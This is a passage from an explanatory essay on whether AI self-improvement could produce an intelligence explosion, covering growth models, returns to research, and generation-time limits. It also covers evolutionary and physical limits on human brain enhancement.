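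Thorstad argues that each doubling helps only a little. He cites research by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. He adds that if intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

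The chess result depends partly on the choice of measure. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains that a given difference in chess rating means the same chance of winning at any level. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade therefore improves linearly in rating, but its odds against the original program grow about tenfold each decade. Neither measure shows how much better the program would be at designing another chess program, which is what the proportionality thesis is about.

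Thorstad's two remaining reasons are bottlenecks and physical constraints. A designer that thinks a thousand times faster may still have to wait for a factory, much as the chemist had to wait for her reaction. Such waits limit the pace of improvement more than its final level, so they mainly count against the word "soon" in the amplification premise. The physical constraints include the size of transistors, which in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and heat, because packing transistors more tightly makes chips harder to cool. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think that humans are near them. He and Thorstad disagree about whether the limits come before or after a hundredfold improvement.

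### A weaker claim

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) respond to critics such as Thorstad by separating a weak hypothesis from a strong one. Both hypotheses predict a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that the weak one has better arguments for it and faces less compelling objections, but is nearly as worrying for AI safety.

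In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety podcast interview recorded in October 2025, Thorstad responds to weak hypotheses of this kind. Under these hypotheses, he says, AI will keep improving, but the improvement need not accelerate and machines need not become orders of magnitude more intelligent than any human. He considers this an entirely different claim from the singularity hypothesis and thinks it needs its own discussion. He objects to people presenting it as what the singularity hypothesis meant all along.

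Thorstad is right that the claims differ, because the amplification premise is about machines far beyond the human level. But evidence against the strong claim may not refute the weak one. For example, if each gain is 5 percent smaller than the one before, intelligence levels off at seven times its starting point. That falls short of the hundredfold standard for an intelligence explosion, but it would still matter enormously to anyone living through it.

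Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also defend the strong hypothesis, using a mathematical model and evidence about progress in machine learning. By default, the number of AI researchers in the model grows in proportion to effective computing power. A commenter on their announcement of the paper objected that copies of one system lack the different ideas, training and backgrounds that separate researchers bring.

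Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher whom a laboratory can duplicate. The copies would all start with the same ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. A laboratory that hired ordinary engineers instead would have to accept less and less able people as it ran out of the best candidates. The commenter agreed that a few copies would increase output roughly in proportion to their number, but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to have all her blind spots.

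If copying works well, research can speed up without any single mind becoming more intelligent. The proportionality thesis would then matter less, because having more researchers could partly make up for shrinking gains in each one's intelligence. This option is not available for enhanced humans, since nobody can copy an adult researcher.

### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky treats the same issue as an investment problem. A mind can use its thinking to get a larger, faster or better-designed brain, then use the extra ability to make further improvements. He calls the gains "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and considers their size the central question.

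He illustrates this with a nuclear reactor, though he does not claim that minds behave like uranium. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. Some neutrons escape without splitting any, so adding uranium raises k by giving each neutron more atoms to hit. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. When the operators shut it down after 28 minutes, the number had grown by a factor of about 16,000.

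In the table of gains above, k corresponds to the size of each gain relative to the one before, so the four rows have values of 1, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.5. Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for minds:

- **k below 1.** If returns are logarithmic, 1,000 units of thinking produce log(1,000), or about 6.9 units of improvement. Reinvesting those gives log(1,006.9), which is still about 6.9. The process stops almost immediately.
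- **k close to 1.** The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, even though it is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they gain. AI might simply join this process and gradually speed it up.
- **k well above 1.** Each improvement makes the next one larger, and an intelligence explosion follows.

Yudkowsky argues for the last possibility, partly from human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, later steps should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. He acknowledges that this version is greatly oversimplified.

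This is some evidence against a structural limit just below the human level. It is weaker evidence for the proportionality thesis, because our ancestors did not design their descendants' brains. Natural selection produced them, and it did not become more effective as brains improved. Elapsed time is also only a rough measure of how much selection took place. Finally, our species may have been lucky, a problem Chalmers discusses in connection with an argument by Shulman and Bostrom. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, anyone able to ask about it must belong to a species in which it did.

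Like Chalmers, Yudkowsky thinks reinvestment could achieve more than human history suggests, because people could not use the gains from farming, science and computing to improve their own brains. An AI could buy more hardware or rewrite its own software, so he expects it to improve much faster than people have. His argument does not establish how much an AI would gain from each change.

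## How returns and cycle time set the pace of repeated improvement

The pace of repeated improvement depends on how much each gain helps with the next one and on how long a round takes. Most mathematical models start with how much each gain helps, and many use this equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the ability that improves, and dA/dt is the speed of improvement. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r describes the returns. When A rises by 1 percent, the speed of improvement rises by about r percent.

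If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, A keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. Mathematicians call the date at which A becomes infinite a singularity. The 1960 forecast of an infinite world population by 2026 came from a curve of this kind.

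The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | A becomes infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | 1,023 years | Never |
| 0.5 | 41 percent longer | 75 years | Never |
| 1 | Equally long | 10 years | Never |
| 1.5 | 29 percent shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 2 | Half as long | 2.0 years | 2 years |

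In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) is not sure that anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. The equation could still describe part of the process well, just as an exponential curve describes the growth of bacteria until they run out of food.

### Crowding and the difficulty of new ideas

To work out r, several recent models start from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

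dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, represents crowding. Twice as many researchers working at once usually make less than twice as much progress, because some duplicate each other's work and all have to coordinate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the staff makes progress only 41 percent faster.

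The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. With a fixed number of researchers, Jones's equation has the same form as the first equation, with r equal to 1 − β. Since β is above zero, r is below 1 and growth is slower than exponential. Steady exponential growth requires more and more researchers, as it did in the chip industry.

AI could change this because better software can supply the extra researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much research it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The research labour is then L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

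dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, r = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. The extra labour then more than makes up for the harder problems. For example, if λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2, and the percentage growth rate rises by about 15 percent each time efficiency doubles.

Ord points out that this models a growing workforce, in which no single researcher has to become more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

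The same formula would apply without computers if a fixed number of people used research to raise their own research output, with C as the number of people. The main difference would be how long they had to wait for each gain.

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from historical data. Dividing Jones's equation by A gives technology's growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. If that rate is constant, L^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so λ/β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research labour. If technology has grown faster than research labour, λ is larger than β.

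Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably passed this test. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. (They also call the ratio r; it is a different number from the exponent above, but both exceed 1 in the same circumstances.) They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if the ratio stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress.

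### Improvement comes in rounds

In these equations, every gain feeds back immediately. In practice, engineers have to design a chip and a factory has to make it before anyone can use it to design the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and argues that most models have neglected it.

Suppose A starts at 1 and rises by A² in each one-year round. It goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is still finite at every date. If A instead grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, it becomes infinite at the end of the first year.

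Ord proves a theorem about when improvement in rounds can produce a singularity. It happens if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up to an infinite total.

If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make A infinite. If the gains add up to a finite total, A approaches a limit however many rounds there are, as in McDermott's objection to Chalmers. If the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds take place by a definite date, and A passes every finite level by then.

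The condition on the gains is easier to meet than the condition on generation times. Adding the same amount in every round is enough, and so is adding 1, ½, ⅓ …, because that sum grows without limit. For the same reason, generation times of 1, ½, ⅓ … years are too long, even though they shrink towards zero, but times that halve in every round are short enough. A singularity therefore depends much more on shortening the rounds than on enlarging the gains.

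Solomonoff's speed explosion meets both conditions. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, the speed becomes infinite after four years.

If nobody can produce a new generation of chips in less than three months, the first four rounds still take 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years, but every later round also takes ¼ of a year. After four years the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on their speed doubles every three months, or grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

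Repeated improvement would be slow in people if each round had to wait for improved children to grow up and work on the next one. At 25 years a round, a hundredfold gain would take 49 rounds of 10 percent, or about 1,200 years. At a month a round, the same gain would take about four years. If people gained 20 percent per round, they would need only 26 rounds, but at 25 years each those would still take 650 years.

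A treatment for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but researchers would still have to test it. If each round of research and testing took five years, 49 rounds would take 245 years.

### Why rounds may not keep getting shorter

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The loops by which AI might improve AI take very different amounts of time. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the software through which a model works, in seconds. But the fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

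Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most significant slow step because they can take three months or more. Developers may avoid or shorten this delay by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training more efficient. It is unknown how much this would help, and they say there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back progress.

More researchers might not help. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, try them and test the results, probably several times over. Jones's equation has no such limit, so enough researchers can produce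 any rate of progress in it, even when crowding is severe.

Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. Better tools can raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes in parallel. If the limit rises at least as fast as the amount of research labour, the standard result is unchanged. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may bring a higher growth rate that does not keep rising. Hardly anyone has studied which of these cases is realistic.

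Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the delay with a reproduction number that resembles Yudkowsky's k. The number is the strength of the feedback from one gain to later research, divided by the rate at which progress gets harder. When it is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. Spending more on researchers and computers speeds up progress, but in the simplest version of the model it does not change this number.

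Extra spending can't multiply a gain by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a three-month cycle, an extra gain can at most double every three months. So heavy spending could produce fast progress without any self-amplification, and a self-amplifying process could look unremarkable at first.

### Phases and ceilings

Ord thinks it quite plausible that a minimum generation time would divide an intelligence explosion into phases. Before the explosion begins, people do the research and progress is exponential at a human pace. AI then takes over more of the work and each round of improvement gets shorter, so the growth rate itself rises. Once the rounds are as short as they can get, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, the gains run out and A levels off.

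Improvement is faster than exponential only in the phase when the rounds get shorter, but society would struggle with any of the later phases. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of human-led AI progress into each year.

He lists several ceilings at which A might level off. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. The next is the amount of intelligence that the available matter and energy can support. Our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding to others would be slow. A could also level off at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, which may be much worse than the best possible hardware and software. Training data may lack information that some skills require. The process might also stall earlier because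 of some weakness in the AI that started it.

These ceilings could be very far apart. A process that stopped at the limits of neural networks might end far below the near-perfect rationality that some discussions of an intelligence explosion assume as the endpoint.

A ceiling can slow improvement well before the process reaches it. In one version of Burtsev's model, progress gets harder at a rate inversely proportional to the room left for improvement. A reproduction number that starts at 2 therefore falls to 1 when half the room is gone, even if the feedback is as strong as ever. A new kind of AI could create more room and restart the process.

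### Measures that go to infinity

A measure of intelligence could reach a singularity while intelligence itself stayed limited. For example, as a person's rate of memory slips falls to zero, the number of steps they have an even chance of getting through rises to infinity. But the only change is that they no longer make memory slips, and they may be no better at having ideas.

Ord gives a similar warning about time horizons, a popular measure of AI progress. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system that never failed at the kinds of computer work in the test would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be poor at learning from a few examples or having original ideas.

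Ord warns that general measures of AI progress, like chess ratings (Elo scores), can make exponential growth look linear. The choice between an ordinary and a logarithmic scale matters less for singularities, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Walsh's objection about logarithmic scales therefore applies to claims that growth is exponential or faster, but not to a claim that it reaches a singularity.

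A singularity would be very hard to recognise in advance. Suppose some measure of intelligence grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If that pattern continued, the measure would still be finite at every date, even though the standard equation would suggest a singularity. Ord regards returns above 1 over some period as limited evidence for an explosion, because returns can change later.

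### The economic models of 2026

Economists published several more detailed models in 2026. In these models, "explosion" generally means growth that keeps accelerating without additional outside inputs, such as more human researchers.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add up all the ways better algorithms affect further improvement. Better algorithms usually leave harder problems for later research, but they also make AI better at doing that research. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1 percent in total. This is the same condition as r being above 1, with r divided into parts that researchers could measure.

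To apply it, Cunningham and colleagues use an index that combines AI systems' scores on many tests. They calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that a point has recently raised it by about 9 percent, and they think this figure has been rising. The 9 percent is the weakest part of the calculation because it is a rough estimate based on reported gains in engineers' productivity.

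It also leaves out research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the taste of AI systems with that of human experts and finds that it improves quickly as the systems become more capable. In a separate forecasting model, better taste alone produced faster and faster progress in 51 percent of simulations. That share rose to 88 percent with the new estimate of how quickly taste improves, which suggests that a single uncertain input can greatly change such forecasts.

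Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of the work more than others, which could cause temporary "growth spurts". If two computations use equal resources and AI makes only one of them more efficient, the total resources needed can fall by half at most. Progress may accelerate while that part improves and then slow down again, as the chemist's did when she had to wait for her reaction.

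*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models feedback between fields of research. Some of this feedback is technological, as when better software speeds up chip design, and some is economic, as when higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes in the model if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

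Fields that cannot sustain acceleration alone can do so together. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software makes software progress 0.7 percent faster and chip progress 0.4 percent faster, while a 1 percent improvement in chips makes chip progress 0.7 percent faster and software progress 0.4 percent faster. Neither field can sustain acceleration by itself, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, progress in each becomes 1.1 percent faster, which is enough to sustain acceleration. Burtsev finds the same effect among competing laboratories that learn from each other.

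In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues found that automating all software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks did not prevent this, as long as automation spread fast enough. The model's weakest assumption is that gains feed back without a minimum delay. If Ord is right about generation times, the model could describe the acceleration well for a while, but not all the way to a singularity.

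The delay may be most serious for hardware. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. These figures are judgements, not measurements, but they suggest that the loops most likely to keep accelerating are also the slower ones. Better software can go into use almost immediately, while new chips and factories often take years.

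Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating many weak researchers as equivalent to one brilliant one. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

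An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same computing power has to cover all of them. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which is the number of times it doubles when the total amount of research done doubles. Capability is measured here as the most research that would be possible with unlimited computing power. The condition for an explosion is that both returns are above 1.

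The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of cases, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The efficiency estimate is particularly uncertain because it comes from dividing efficiency's annual growth rate, 0.92, by that of research labour, 0.86. One of the four sources behind the 0.92 gives only 0.09, and using that source alone would put the return at about 0.1.

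The most doubtful assumption is that computing power matters only for running AI researchers. Researchers also need it for experiments, which the model leaves out. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in very large systems, but they can already predict some large-scale results from very small ones.

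## Whether evolution has left easy gains in the human brain

Evolution made our ancestors far more intelligent over millions of years. This shows that brains can improve, but it also gives a reason to doubt that easy improvements remain. If a simple change made people much cleverer without any drawbacks, a mutation would probably have produced it long ago. People with the mutation would have left more descendants, and by now everyone would have it.

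Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, states the conclusion as a rule: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is a mouse in a Daniel Keyes story about an operation that makes first the mouse and then a man brilliant, but the gain soon fades. Yudkowsky was writing a guide for people who wanted to alter brains, and he did not treat the rule as absolute. He compares it to Murphy's law, which engineers should know even though things don't always go wrong. The essayist Gwern developed the idea in *The Algernon Argument* (2010).

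The argument depends on three premises: greater intelligence helped our ancestors leave more descendants, mutations could produce a change that increased it, and selection had enough time to spread that change. If all three are true and we still lack the change, it probably has a hidden drawback, but if any is false, the change could have no drawback and still not have evolved.

### Three ways round the argument

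In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turn the argument into a question about any proposed enhancement: why have we not already evolved to be that way? They accept three kinds of answer.

One reason evolution may have left easy gains is that conditions have changed. Our ancestors often went hungry, so a strong appetite and a tendency to store fat helped them survive. Where food is always available, the same traits cause obesity and diabetes. Attempts to reduce appetite had achieved little when Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe published *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), but they saw no evolutionary reason why such attempts should fail. In a trial published the same year, people taking semaglutide, a drug that reduces appetite, lost about 15 percent of their weight in 68 weeks, compared with 2 percent on placebo. Attention may be similar. A hunter absorbed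 in one task might miss a predator, but an office worker may need to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours.

Another answer is that people want things that selection does not favour. Contraception is the clearest example, because it works well but a trait that prevented its owner from having children could not spread. Greater intelligence might be another, since people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies. But Bostrom and Sandberg warn that if nobody can explain how an enhancement would have reduced fitness (the number of descendants a person leaves), it may do so through a serious side effect that nobody has noticed.

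The last answer is that evolution could not have produced the change. No mutation can make a chemical element such as iodine, but, as the blogger mariven points out, people can add it to salt. Extra iodine raised children's test scores in the trials in New Zealand and Albania, though only by correcting a deficiency. Evolution can also get stuck when every small step makes things worse. A smaller appendix may be more prone to infection, so selection might be unable to shrink it away even if having none would be better, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one step. Yudkowsky similarly suggests combining changes to the brain that would each do harm alone but help together.

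A good explanation of why evolution has not already made an improvement removes one reason to expect an enhancement to fail, but it does not show that the enhancement works. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest low-dose aspirin, because fast blood clotting was more useful when people were wounded more often. In 2022, the US task force whose earlier advice they cite recommended that people aged 60 or over not start taking aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, because the risk of bleeding cancelled out the benefit.

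### Too much of one ability, or too little of another

An enhancement can worsen performance even on the task it is meant to improve. Suppose someone looking for ideas gets a fraction 1 − e^(−0.6t) of the ideas an approach offers by spending t minutes on it, and switching to a new approach takes five minutes. They do best by switching after about three minutes, which yields an average of 0.104 of an approach per minute. Switching after one minute yields only 0.075, and switching after ten minutes yields 0.067. A drug that made people more persistent would help those who give up too early and hinder everyone else.

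Some trials of stimulants fit this pattern: people who score low without the drug improve on it, while those who score high don't improve or do worse. The pattern can also arise by chance, because some people score low without the drug on a bad day and would probably do better on another day whatever they took.

Improving one ability can also weaken another. Suppose two abilities share a fixed amount of brain tissue, and each one's score is the square root of its share. With equal shares, both score 0.71. Moving a tenth of all the tissue from the second ability to the first raises the first score by 0.067 and lowers the second by 0.075, so their total falls slightly. Moving three tenths makes the total fall about ten times as much. Small departures from the best balance therefore reduce the total very little. If the first ability is twice as valuable as the second in modern life, the small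 shift becomes a clear gain.

Better memory can come with a hidden drawback, as experiments on mice show. In 1999, Tang and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in memory, and the mice learned faster and remembered for longer. Two years later, Wei and colleagues found that mice with this change also reacted more strongly to lasting pain.

The evidence in people is weaker. People with large working memories are more likely to miss their own name in a conversation they are trying to ignore, but this is hardly a serious disadvantage today. Cochran, Hardy and Harpending proposed in 2006 that certain inherited diseases are common among Ashkenazi Jews because carrying one copy of a disease gene raises intelligence. Their evidence was circumstantial, such as the occupations of patients with one of the diseases, and chance can also make rare diseases common in a population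 descended from a few people. Bostrom and Sandberg treat the idea as a prediction that researchers could test by measuring carriers' IQs.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If trade-offs between abilities explained most of the differences between people, we would expect the opposite. This suggests that some people's brains work better in general, and that a gain in one ability need not always reduce another. Trade-offs could still exist, just as rich people tend to have both larger houses and better cars even though nobody can spend the same money on both.

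### Birth and childhood

A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Anthropologists long thought that a wider pelvis would make walking less efficient, and that human anatomy was therefore a compromise between efficient walking and a large brain. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that caesarean sections have partly removed this limit on brain size.

The explanation is now disputed. Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that birth happens when the fetus is about to need more energy than its mother's metabolism can supply. In 2015, Warrener and colleagues measured the energy people used to walk and run, and found that wider hips did not increase it. Others still think the pelvis matters, perhaps because a wider birth canal would give less support to the organs above it. The disagreement affects what medicine could achieve, since a caesarean avoids the limit set by a narrow pelvis but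 does not increase the mother's energy supply.

Neither limit applies directly to the adult brain, which is more than three times as large as a newborn's. But brain growth after birth also takes a lot of energy, because a newborn's brain uses about 60 percent of the body's energy. Slower development could spread this demand over more years, but a longer childhood once raised the chance of dying before having children. The programmer Finney (2002) points out that people today could tolerate both larger heads at birth and a few more years of childhood.

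The benefit of a larger brain might still be modest. Bostrom and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and cognitive ability, while a 2015 meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues found 0.24. Even if brain size caused the whole correlation, a brain one standard deviation larger would add only about 4 to 6 IQ points.

### Whether evolution had enough time

Finney doubts that evolution has tried every simple way to increase intelligence. He estimates that evolution had about a million years, or 50,000 generations, to do so. Bacteria that divide once an hour go through that many generations in about six years.

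This is long enough for a useful mutation to spread. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes 9,200 generations to go from 0.01 percent of the population to half of it. With a 10 percent advantage, it takes 92. They describe the mutation as recessive, meaning it works only in people with two copies, but their figures are right only for one that helps in a single copy. A recessive mutation with a 0.1 percent advantage would need about ten million generations, because at first almost nobody would have two copies.

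A useful mutation also has to appear and then survive its first few generations. Most new mutations die out by chance because few people carry them. If a mutation's advantage s is small, its chance of survival is about 2s, so a mutation with a 0.1 percent advantage disappears about 998 times out of 1,000.

The table gives a rough estimate of the chance that a useful change would have appeared and taken hold within 50,000 generations. It assumes a population of 10,000 breeding adults, in which a given one-letter change to DNA would have appeared about four times in that time. The last column is for changes that any of ten different mutations could produce.

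| Advantage | Generations to spread | Chance with one possible mutation | Chance with ten possible mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,200 | 1% | 8% |
| 1% | 920 | 8% | 55% |
| 10% | 92 | 50% | Over 99% |

These figures support Finney on small advantages and Yudkowsky on large ones. Evolution would probably have found a change that greatly increased fitness if many mutations could produce it, but it could easily have missed many changes that increased it only slightly. The advantage in the table is in number of descendants, not intelligence, so a mutation that added 30 IQ points might have given a hunter-gatherer only a small advantage. Evolution could then have missed that mutation too.

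### Whether human intelligence was still rising

Some people argue that evolution was still increasing human intelligence when civilisation began. Farming, cities and science all appeared within about 12,000 years, a very short time for evolution. If intelligence had already reached its limit, it would be a coincidence for that limit to be just high enough for civilisation. More likely, people began to build civilisation soon after they became able to, while further gains were still possible.

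The argument for easy gains assumes that intelligence determined when civilisation began. But people in at least ten separate regions took up farming within several thousand years of one another, after the last ice age. A warmer and more stable climate explains this better than a rise in intelligence in all those places at once. People may have been intelligent enough to farm long before the climate allowed it.

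Harmful mutations are a better reason to think that gains remain. Suppose that a gene is newly damaged in one of every 100,000 copies that parents pass on, and that each damaged copy reduces a person's fitness by 1 percent. Selection removes damaged copies as fast as mutation adds them once they make up 0.1 percent of all copies of that gene. If 5,000 genes like this affected the brain, the average person would carry ten damaged copies.

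Replacing harmful mutations with the normal versions of the genes could improve a person's thinking without a biological trade-off. Algernon's law doesn't rule this out, because evolution has already found the better version of each gene. But the gain would come from many small repairs that differ from person to person, and nobody knows how intelligent a person with no harmful mutations would be.

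### Ancient DNA

In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for recent selection in the DNA of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East and 6,438 modern people. They tested whether each genetic variant became steadily more or less common over time, beyond what changes in ancestry could explain. They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99 percent. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks welcomes the result as confirmation of a model his group proposed almost 20 years earlier.

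Akbari and colleagues also combined many variants into polygenic scores, which predict traits from DNA. The average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations in 10,000 years, with most of the rise occurring more than 2,000 years ago. If ability rose with the score, our ancestors' brains were not at an evolutionary limit when farming began. But the rise was only about 0.002 standard deviations per generation and involved hundreds of variants, so it doesn't show that a simple change can have a large effect.

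The rise is 0.74 standard deviations of the polygenic score, which captures only part of the genetic differences in test performance and none of the changes in how people lived. It therefore does not mean that average IQ increased by 11 points.

Earlier reports of selection for height weakened after researchers corrected for differences in ancestry, and 20 of 38 results from previous searches for selection failed to reappear in the new study. The trend in the intelligence score remained after the correction for ancestry. For years of schooling, a related trait, the trend also appeared when Akbari and colleagues used genetic effects measured in East Asians, whose ancestry could not have produced the same error. The support was weaker in the strictest test, which used effects measured within families, where the schooling trend was only just significant before correcting for the number of traits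 tested.

It is also unclear what selection favoured, since there were no intelligence tests or schools for most of this period. Many of the same variants are associated with lower body fat, so selection may have acted on metabolism instead. The variants associated with brain volume showed no trend. The study's clearest evidence of faster selection in the Bronze Age concerns immunity and metabolism, although the introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* lists intelligence among the traits whose genes changed most in that period. Selection can also change direction. In Iceland, variants associated with more schooling became less common over the past century.

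### Which gains remain possible

Algernon's law is good evidence against claims that a cheap pill or a single gene could make healthy people much more intelligent without drawbacks. Anyone who makes such a claim should be able to explain why evolution did not produce the same effect. The argument is much weaker against small gains, which evolution could easily have missed, and against gains with drawbacks that people can now tolerate, and it hardly applies to designs that mutations could not produce.

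These sources of improvement also differ in how far they could go. Adapting the brain to plentiful food would bring gains only until the brain suited the new conditions, and the gains from repairing harmful mutations would end when none remained. Designs that evolution could not reach have no obvious limit, but they would require a far better understanding of the brain than anyone has today.

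## Physical limits on brains and on computers

Some changes that would improve the human brain may never have arisen during evolution, and others may be impossible in a brain made of neurons. More neurons, faster signals, denser packing and more activity all seem as if they should help. None of these changes is physically impossible, but each takes up space, uses energy or makes the brain less reliable, which can cancel much of the gain.

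### How a neuron sends a signal

The inside of a resting neuron is about 70 thousandths of a volt more negative than the outside. Pumps in the cell's membrane use energy to maintain this difference, pushing sodium out and bringing potassium in. The membrane also contains ion channels, proteins that open and close to control the flow of ions. When enough sodium channels open at one point, sodium rushes in and the voltage jumps, which opens the channels further along. The result is a spike, a pulse lasting about a millisecond that travels down the axon, the long fibre that carries signals away from the cell.

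The axon branches and ends in thousands of synapses, or junctions with other neurons. A spike that arrives at a synapse may release a packet of chemicals, which opens channels in the next neuron and makes it more or less likely to spike. The pumps then return the sodium and potassium, which takes much of the brain's energy.

### More neurons

If a brain had twice as many neurons and each still connected to the same share of the others, it would have four times as many connections. It would also have at least twice the volume, so distances within it would grow by at least 26 percent, and the total length of wiring would grow about fivefold. The extra wiring would push the neurons further apart, which would make the wires longer again.

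As brains get larger, each neuron connects to a smaller share of the others. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes how larger species have more specialised brain areas, with dense connections inside each area and few between them. Even so, white matter (mostly long axons) grows faster than grey matter (which contains the cell bodies). The neurobiologist Mark Changizi regards the specialisation as a way of coping with the wiring problem, not as a sign of intelligence. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but cows are no cleverer than mice.

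Primates partly avoid the problem because most of their neurons stay small as the brain grows. When brain mass doubles from one primate species to another, the number of neurons roughly doubles too, whereas in rodents it rises by only about 60 percent. At that rate, a rodent brain with a hundred times as many neurons would be about 900 times as heavy.

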